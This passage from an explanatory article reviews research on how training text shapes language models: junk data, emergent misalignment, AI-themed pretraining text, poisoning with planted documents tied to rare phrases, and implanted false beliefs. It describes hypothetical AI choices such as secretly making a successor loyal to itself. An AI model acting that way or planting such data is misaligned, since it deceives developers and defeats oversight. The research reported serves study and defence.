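Poor training text may also harm larger models. On the science questions without step-by-step reasoning, the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 57.8 to 52.7, and that of the 8-billion version from 47.5 to 41.6. The paper gives no comparison-post result for the larger model, but in the smaller one, comparison posts caused about a fifth of the fall.

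Some of the damage also depends on how strongly each example changes the model. When the researchers made each change ten times smaller, the gap on long-text tests between models trained on junk posts and models trained on comparison posts shrank from 19 points to 4. The gap on science questions hardly changed, from 4.6 points to 4.1.

All these models had finished their ordinary training before they were trained on posts alone. During pretraining, the same posts would be mixed with a vast amount of other text. Xing and colleagues make this point and limit their claim to updates of an existing model. The result is therefore most relevant to a company that keeps a chatbot current by training it on a social media feed. The extra tests make the original result more credible, but the same team ran them, and an independent replication with repeated training runs would be more convincing.

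### Can better text repair the model?

Xing and colleagues tried to repair the Llama model by training it on up to 50,000 examples of instructions and answers, which contained almost five times as many tokens as the junk. The gap between the damaged model and the original narrowed from 23 points to 9 on long texts and from 27 to 17 on the danger rating, but only from 20 to 17 on reasoning. Training on up to 2.4 million tokens of clean web pages helped less than training on the instructions.

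These gaps overstate how much of the junk's effect remained, because even the model trained on comparison posts scored 5 points below the original on reasoning. The repairs also used very little text compared with pretraining, which can use trillions of tokens. The damage persisted after a modest amount of better text, but it may not be permanent.

The damaged model skipped its reasoning less often when a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, pointed out the faults in each answer. After six rounds, it skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model. When the damaged model criticised its own answers, it made more errors than before. GPT-4o-mini also supplied facts and corrected logic, so the improvement doesn't prove that the damaged model's own ability was intact.

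### Giving a machine a personality test

The paper claims that training on junk posts increases "dark traits" such as psychopathy. The researchers measured these traits with TRAIT, a test that describes everyday situations and offers several responses, some typical of people who score high on a trait and some typical of people who score low. Llama's psychopathy score was 39.7 after training on the comparison posts and 75.7 after training on the junk posts.

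Llama's psychopathy score was only 2.2 before further training, and even long posts that nobody had liked raised it a great deal. In the other three models, the score rose from 0.3 to 1.1, from 0.8 to 2.1 and from 4.4 to 12.2. Under the content definition, junk raised Llama's psychopathy score but slightly lowered its scores for narcissism and readiness to manipulate others.

The scores also seem sensitive to details of the experiment. In the original table on the project page of *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Llama scored 57.2 for psychopathy after training on a mixture that was half junk. In the revised version, where the mixture contained different comparison posts, it scored 29.4.

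Xing and colleagues defend the test because it asks for decisions in particular situations, which are closer to behaviour than an answer to "Are you talkative?" that a model could make up. They also cite evidence that changes in wording have little effect on TRAIT results. This reasonably answers the worry that questionnaires are unreliable, but it doesn't establish that a model has anything like a human personality. The danger ratings are easier to interpret because they record how a model responds to requests it should refuse.

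### Bad advice on one subject can spread

Junk posts cover many subjects, so they unsurprisingly change a model in several ways. Narrower training data can also have broad effects. Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a limited kind of bad example, such as code with security flaws, could make it misbehave on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A model is aligned if it behaves as its developers intend.

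*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers on a general test rose from 0% to 40.7%. The model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The original model's internal pattern for honesty survived the bad training. The researchers had identified a direction in the original model's internal activity that corresponded to honest answers. When they pushed the damaged model's activity in that direction, a technique called steering, its honesty score rose to 75–79%, higher than before the bad training. But 21–24% of its answers on the general test were still misaligned, so restoring honesty was not enough to restore good conduct.

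*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that after narrow training, some questions were much more likely than others to produce misaligned answers. The model's internal activity before that training partly predicted which ones. What a model learned earlier therefore seems to influence where later damage appears.

They also compared a model's internal activity before and after the narrow training, and found that it had shifted in similar directions for the training examples and the test questions. A likely explanation is that training on reckless financial advice makes the model more likely to write as a reckless adviser would on any subject, as well as teaching it bad facts about money. The similar shifts fit this explanation but don't prove it.

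### Does text about AI shape how a model behaves?

Pretraining text includes a great deal about AI, from films about murderous computers to research papers on how a model might deceive its makers. A model may learn from such text how an AI typically behaves, then behave that way when a developer asks it to act as an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

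The researchers tested the idea by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most text about AI, which was about 9% of the pretraining collection, and repeated other text to replace it. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, such as news articles, lectures and stories, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

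The researchers then asked each model questions about situations with two possible actions. For instance, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' stated goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI designing it. One set of questions was based on articles and interviews about AI safety, and the invented documents covered similar situations. A second set was based on textbooks and had no matching documents.

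| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, matched questions | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to questions the researchers had written no documents for. The bad examples added only 6 points on questions with matching documents and nothing on the others. Perhaps ordinary web text already contains so many stories about dangerous AI that adding more teaches the model little.

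A model that answered at random would choose the harmful action half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% may mean that it had no strong tendency either way. The 9% result for good examples is far from chance, but some of the invented documents describe almost the same choices as the matched questions. The study's error bars cover eight ways of wording each question, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the models again.

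Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining, so Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, including more than 150,000 examples about safety. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had learned from good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The pretraining text still affected behavior after post-training, although the post-training examples dealt mostly with people misusing AI and not with AI seeking power or deceiving its developers. Learning from good examples lowered the average score across seven tests of general ability by at most 4 points.

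After post-training, the model trained on stories of badly behaved AI also made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary one. The stories had made it slightly worse at first, but they had apparently also made it easier to improve.

### When abusive text helps

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had already found a similar result with abusive language. Many developers remove such text before pretraining, presumably because models imitate what they learn from. The effects are hard to remove later. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reported that further training on selected text made models less likely to produce abusive language unprompted, but certain prompts could still elicit it.

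Li and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of clean web pages from C4, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, most of it abusive. The amount of clean text stayed the same, and the 4chan text made up as much as 25% of the total. A moderate amount of 4chan text slightly improved scores on a test of general knowledge, and the models became steadily better at recognising abuse as its share grew.

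As expected, the models also wrote more abusive text without steering. But when the researchers steered them away from abuse, models trained on some 4chan text were less abusive than those trained only on clean pages. Beyond a certain share of 4chan text, the steered models became more abusive again. Li and colleagues describe a 25% share as deliberately exaggerated and do not recommend it.

Their explanation is that a model needs to have seen abuse to represent it separately from other ideas. Concepts correspond to directions in the model's internal activity, and a model has more concepts than separate directions, so some have to overlap. The researchers measure the overlap, which they call entanglement, as

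entanglement of a concept = the largest value of |v · w|,

where v is the concept's direction, w is the direction of any other concept, and both have length 1. The result is 0 when the concept has a direction of its own and 1 when it shares one completely.

Suppose the direction for insults has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medical terms. Pushing the model 10 units away from insults would also push it 8 units away from medical terms, and it would become worse at answering health questions. With an overlap of 0.2, the same push would move it only 2 units away from medical terms.

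Li and colleagues trained a miniature model that had to fit 12 patterns into 4 dimensions. When they gave it more examples of a rare pattern, that pattern became much less entangled with the others. In larger models, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity also detected abuse slightly better if the model had learned from 4chan.

This result is compatible with the damage from junk posts because the two studies trained their models differently. Li and colleagues added abusive text to a full training set of clean text, while Xing and colleagues briefly trained finished models on posts alone. The benefit also depends on someone correcting the model afterwards, since without that step the added text leaves it more abusive. Abuse is easy to identify from its wording, so the finding may not apply to plausible falsehoods, which would be much harder to steer a model away from.

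### Planted documents

People sometimes feed poor text to a model on purpose. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours online because users had provoked it into posting offensive messages. Today an attacker can publish web pages and wait for developers to collect them for pretraining.

Such pages may need to make up only a small part of the collection. Xing and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yiming Zhang and colleagues in which controlling 0.1% of the pretraining text was enough to plant harmful behaviour, such as promoting a false belief or refusing to give useful answers. But 0.1% of a 500-billion-token collection is 500 million tokens, or thousands of books.

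Souly and colleagues (2025) concluded that an attack's success depends more on the number of planted documents than on their share of the training text, and that the number needed stays roughly constant as models and their training sets grow. If so, adding good text does not weaken the attack. In the junk experiments, by contrast, a mixture of good and bad posts did much less harm than junk alone.

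The likely reason is that a planted document can link unusual behaviour to a rare phrase, and hardly any other training text contains the phrase to weaken that link. It is probably harder to change what a model writes about a common subject, such as whether vaccines cause autism, because the planted pages have to compete with many accurate ones.

### Propaganda in chatbots' answers

Chatbots sometimes repeat claims from propaganda sites, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the sites publish so much text that models learn the claims in training. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* warns of this risk, noting that organised groups already flood the web with false content and can use language models to produce more of it cheaply. It does not measure how much this content has changed models' answers.

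The other explanation is that many chatbots search the web while they answer and base their reply on what they find. If only a propaganda site has written about a subject, the search may return nothing else. The same lack of other sources can mislead people who search online to check a false story.

Suppose a resident of the invented town asks a chatbot whether the new plant put forty people in hospital. The chatbot finds only the evening paper's story and copies of it, and answers yes. The model may never have learned anything about the plant, and its answer could change as soon as the hospital publishes a denial.

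Researchers can test whether a chatbot's false claims come from search results or from training by asking the same questions with search on and off. A false claim that appears only with search on probably came from the pages the chatbot found, while one that appears with search off must come from the model, which either learned it in training or made it up. Researchers can also compare answers to obscure questions with answers to questions that reliable news organisations have covered widely. If propaganda appears mainly in answers to the obscure questions, gaps in search results are the more likely cause. Publishing accurate pages on neglected subjects would then help immediately, whereas a falsehood learned in pretraining could persist until developers retrain or correct the model.

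## How should a learning system weight its sources?

A learning system should give more weight to sources that are right more often, and it should count copies of one report only once. This is simple if the system knows how accurate its sources are, but it usually has to estimate their accuracy from the same reports it is trying to judge. Copying can then make the worst sources look like the best. In experiments with language models, labelling text with its source offset much of the harm from trivial text, even though none of that text was deleted. But labels don't reliably stop a model from learning falsehoods, and a model that reads conflicting documents can favour a claim because it appears twice.

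### Weighting by accuracy

Suppose several sources answer the same yes-or-no question, each is right with a known probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982, as *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) recounts, that the best rule is a weighted vote in which each source has

weight = log(p / (1 − p)).

The fraction is the odds that the source is right. Independent evidence multiplies the odds under Bayes' rule, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

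| How often the source is right | Odds | Weight (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

One source that is right 90% of the time outweighs five that are right 60% of the time, but not six. Its weight is 2.20, compared with a total of 2.03 for the five and 2.43 for the six. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the better source has a 54% chance of being right when five of the weaker sources disagree with it and a 44% chance when six do.

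A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, because its answers are no better than coin tosses. One that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so its "yes" counts as evidence for "no". The rule also assumes that a source is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. The evening paper in the invented town prints most rumours whether or not they are true, so it would need one weight for printing a story and another for leaving it out.

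A short track record can give a source too much weight. A new paper that has answered ten questions correctly has a measured accuracy of 100%, so its weight is infinite and it outweighs a thousand others. A common remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one to its record. The paper's accuracy then becomes 11 out of 12, and its weight is 2.40.

### Estimating accuracy without the answers

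In 1979, Dawid and Skene described a way to estimate the accuracy of doctors who had assessed the same patients and disagreed, when nobody knew the correct assessments. A simplified version has four steps:

1. Take the majority's answer to each question as provisionally true.
2. Score each source by how often it matches these answers.
3. Turn the scores into weights and vote again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

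Suppose five papers each answer ten yes-or-no questions about the town's water plant. One question is whether the plant failed its purity test. Papers A and B say yes, and C, D and E say no.

| | Matches with the majority | Weight | Matches after voting again | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (each) | 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 9 of 10 | 2.20 |
| C, D and E (each) | 7 of 10 | 0.85 | 6 of 10 | 0.41 |

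C, D and E win the plain vote on the purity test, but in the weighted vote A and B have a total weight of about 2.8 and the other three have 2.5, so the answer changes to yes. The other nine answers stay the same. In the next round A and B lead by 4.4 to 1.2, and nothing changes after that. Dawid and Skene's own method uses probabilities instead of settled answers and estimates how often each doctor makes each kind of mistake.

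*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, 2015) applied a similar idea to the web, scoring pages by whether their facts were correct rather than by how many other pages linked to them. Programs extracted 2.8 billion facts, which the researchers used to estimate the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. Because a program can misread an accurate page, the model estimated the programs' errors and the pages' errors together. If one program finds the same odd birthplace on hundreds of otherwise accurate pages, for instance, it has probably misread them.

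Manual checks of a sample supported the scores. But the method tests only for false facts, so the town's morning paper, whose only fault is what it leaves out, would get an excellent score.

Copying defeats these methods because it produces agreement without accuracy. Suppose C, D and E are right 60% of the time but now print identical answers, while A and B work independently and are each right 90% of the time. The three copies win every plain vote, so they score 100%. Paper A scores only 58%, because it matches them only when both are right (0.9 × 0.6) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.4). Repeating the steps doesn't help, because the provisional answers never change.

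A system can look for copying by checking whether sources share unusual mistakes, such as the same misspelt name. Comparing sources can't reveal an error they all share, such as a wrong figure that five newspapers all took from the council. The surest protection is to test the sources on some questions whose answers are known from elsewhere.

A person who grades others by agreement faces a related problem. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who estimate an expert's accuracy from how often they expect to agree with the expert. By the same arithmetic as before, a judge who is right 60% of the time agrees with a 90% expert on 58% of questions and with a 60% expert on 52%. If she treats these figures as the experts' accuracies and weights their votes accordingly, five of the weaker experts will outvote the strong one, who would win under the correct weights.

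### Filter, repeat or label

Developers of language models have to weight sources across trillions of tokens. They can delete poor text before pretraining, show the model good text more often, or keep everything and label where it came from.

Filtering usually relies on a small program that scores each page, often by how closely it resembles text developers already consider good, such as Wikipedia. Filtering helps less once a collection is fairly clean. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on web pages that such a program had already selected. When they used the program again to keep the best 70% of a larger pool, the average score across ten tests rose only from 55.7 to 56.0.

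Repeating good text also brings diminishing returns. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models on biographies of invented people, with facts such as each person's birth date, university and employer. They measured how many bits of these facts a model stored per parameter, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Models trained on each fact 100 times stored about one bit per parameter, and models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about two.

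Allen-Zhu and Li then added junk, so that seven eighths of the text came from biographies of 100 million other people. There were so many of these people that each appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. Their biographies were no less accurate than the useful ones, so the experiment tests the effect of trivial text, not false text.

| Training text | Times the model met each useful fact | Useful facts stored, compared with no junk |
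|---|---|---|
| Useful text only | 100 | 100% |
| With junk | 100 | As little as 5% |
| With junk | 300 | About 33% |
| With junk | 1,000 | About 77% |
| With junk, useful text labelled | 100 | About 50% |
| With junk, useful text labelled | 300 | About 100% |

The label was a single special token at the start of every useful biography. Nobody told the model what the token meant, but through training it came to learn more from the text that followed. Junk that repeated facts about the same 1,000 people did no harm even without labels, probably because the model quickly learned those facts and had little more to store.

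Gao and colleagues tested source labels on pages from the web, which has millions of sources. They put the website's name before each page for the first 90% of training and left the names out for the last 10%. The resulting model scored 56.7 on average, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without labels, which needed 50% more text to reach 56.7. The last stage mattered because a model trained with labels throughout scored only 50.3 when tested without them.

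The gain averaged only one point, each version was trained only once, and scores fell on three of the ten tests. But labels also helped in models of other sizes and with other collections of web pages, so the gain is probably real.

Labels may help mainly by grouping similar texts together, rather than by showing the model which sites are reliable. Replacing each site's name with its own random string worked just as well, and labels that gave only the page's topic did almost as well. The finished model did associate site names with quality, however. On common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% when a trivia site's name came before the question and 53.6% when 4chan's did.

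Training with labels can also make a model perform worse when they are missing. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages with known rules and found that models trained with labels did worse on short prompts but caught up on longer ones. A model that always receives a label has less need to learn to recognise a source from a few words.

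### Learning which labels to rely on

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested more directly whether a model can learn that a source is reliable. The researchers gave famous people meaningless nicknames and trained a model on definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and on questions and answers about the people behind the nicknames. Each definition carried one of two tags, both random strings. Definitions with one tag (the reliable one) always matched the answers, and definitions with the other never did.

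Next, they trained the model on definitions of new nicknames, using both tags but no questions. When they later asked about the new nicknames, the model made more use of the definitions with the reliable tag. The difference was small but clear across 20 runs.

The model also learned some of the material tagged unreliable, although doing so could make its answers in training worse. On one test, it learned definitions with a new tag better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. Both results suggest the model learned something about reliability but didn't apply it consistently.

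In another version, 95% of the definitions tagged reliable were true. False definitions with that tag still influenced the model more than true definitions tagged unreliable, even though the training answers contradicted the false ones. Relying on a source's good record is sensible on average, but it gives people a reason to forge signs of reliability. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also warn that widespread conspiracy theories could appear reliable because they are consistent with one another.

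### Training on text marked as false

Stating plainly that a text is untrue gives only partial protection. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". The model used the "is" statements more than the "is not" statements when asked whom a nickname referred to, but no more when asked about details, such as the country where the person had lived.

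Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters. For each of 24 false claims, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that presented the claim as true. They trained the model on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Afterward, the model usually treated a claim as true unless it contradicted basic knowledge. After training on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, for example, a model might use that temperature when asked to write code for an oven.

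When the researchers later told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, its answers changed only slightly. Putting disclaimers in the training documents reduced the training's effect only for egregious claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model had probably learned a great deal about gravity that contradicted this claim, but very little that contradicted a plausible falsehood. Labels therefore seem more useful for trivial text than for believable false text, which developers would do better to delete if they can identify it.

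Direct questions are an incomplete test of what a model has absorbed. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on unmarked false text. The models gave the false answer to direct questions at least 95.8% of the time. But in a card game where the best choice depended on the same facts, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true text. Conversely, a later correction can restore the right answer to the direct question without correcting the decisions based on it.

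Tian and Rizoiu also used misleading Facebook posts about arrests for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Some models' outputs omitted the exaggerated number but still included the claim that people had been arrested for arson. Misleading wording produced the same claim even when every post gave the number as 24, so a filter that checked only the number would have missed the problem.

### When documents conflict

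Many chatbots also read documents while they answer, so they have to weight sources on the spot. Earlier studies found that models tend to follow documents that are more relevant to the question, agree with what the model learned in training, or make claims that appear more often, but none of these traits makes a document reliable.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how much the source matters to 13 openly available models. They gave each model two tables about an invented person, place or event that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and asked about that detail. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and calculated

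effect of the sources = probability of an answer with sources named − probability without them.

Suppose a model assigns "1970" a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 62% when the table with 1970 comes from a civil registry and the table with 1980 comes from a social media user, the effect of the sources is 12 percentage points.

Government agencies generally had the most influence, followed by newspapers and then by individuals and social media users. Newspapers with more readers and users with more followers also had more influence. But repeating a social media claim could reverse this order. The table shows how much three kinds of repetition changed the models' answers when a government agency disagreed with the claim:

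| How the social media claim appeared | Average change |
|---|---|
| Two users named above one table | 6 points |
| Two users, each with an identical table | 34 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30 points |

A log-odds rule would give two independent users the same total weight whether one table was attributed to both or each had a separate table, and it would ignore a second copy from the same user. The models instead responded strongly to repeated text and only weakly to an additional user. Repetition had this effect even when the table had no source, so someone could influence a chatbot's answer by filling its search results with copies.

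Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give the same answers whether or not a table was repeated. Together with an instruction about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72% of the original preference between sources. Removing duplicates before the model reads them would be simpler, but real copies are often reworded, and independent reports may look like duplicates.

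The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025 and chose between two answers without reasoning step by step, so newer chatbots may do better. The study also can't show whether the models ranked the sources correctly, because the sources were invented and have no track record. Asking a chatbot which source is more credible doesn't reliably show which one it follows. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model called one source more credible but had followed the other.

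*The SMeL Test* (2025) sets tasks with a right response. For instance, a model should decline to answer a factual question if the only document that answers it is fan fiction. Schuster and colleagues tested models on pairs of tables with no good basis for choosing between them, and most of the models rarely declined to answer, even when "can't be answered" was an option.

### Who decides which text is good?

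Developers who filter text by its resemblance to Wikipedia are partly selecting for style. Suppose a plant worker in the invented town describes a leak accurately in the local dialect, while the company falsely denies it in the style of an encyclopedia. The filter could delete the worker's account and keep the denial. A model trained on the remaining text would not learn that the leak happened, and would probably be worse at understanding the dialect.

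Weighting sources by type has a similar drawback. Schuster and colleagues regard trust in institutions as generally good, but point out that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalised people can sometimes be more credible than the official account. If the council conceals the leak, a system that always gives the council more weight than residents will be wrong on the question that matters most to them. Methods that score sources by agreement make this worse, because they lower the score of a resident who is right when everyone else is wrong.

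Estimating accuracy separately for each subject would reduce the problem. The worker could then have a high weight on leaks and a low one on council budgets. But each estimate would be based on fewer answers, so luck would affect the weights more.

Deleting too much can also leave a model with no examples of bad text to learn from. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on a moderate amount of abusive text made models better at recognising abuse and easier to steer away from producing it. A model trained without propaganda may be equally bad at recognising propaganda. Labelling's main advantage over filtering is that it keeps such examples in the training data, but the evidence from text marked as false suggests that the model will also absorb some of their claims.

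### How far the comparison with people goes

Repeating a claim can sway both people and language models, even when the repetition adds no evidence. A sign that a source is unreliable tends to help both more when it comes with the information than when it comes later. People can also remember a claim but forget that its source was bad, much as a model can learn the details in a sentence even when the sentence begins by denying them.

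People and models may show these similarities for different reasons. The effect of repetition on people is usually explained by ease of processing, but nobody has shown that this plays any part in models. Schuster and colleagues say that models pick up human patterns from their training text, and that this does not mean the models have preferences or beliefs.

People can still rate a statement as truer weeks after first seeing it, but a table that a chatbot reads twice while answering has no effect after the conversation ends unless someone saves it or trains the model on it. Slocum and colleagues found that counterarguments dislodged false claims much more easily when the claims were in a model's instructions than when they were in its training text. People don't have such a sharp division between what they read and what they learn.

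Developers can also remove a newspaper from everything a model will learn from, or attach a source to every page, which nobody can do for a human reader. But they have to check doubtful stories before training, whereas a reader can check a story when she comes across it.
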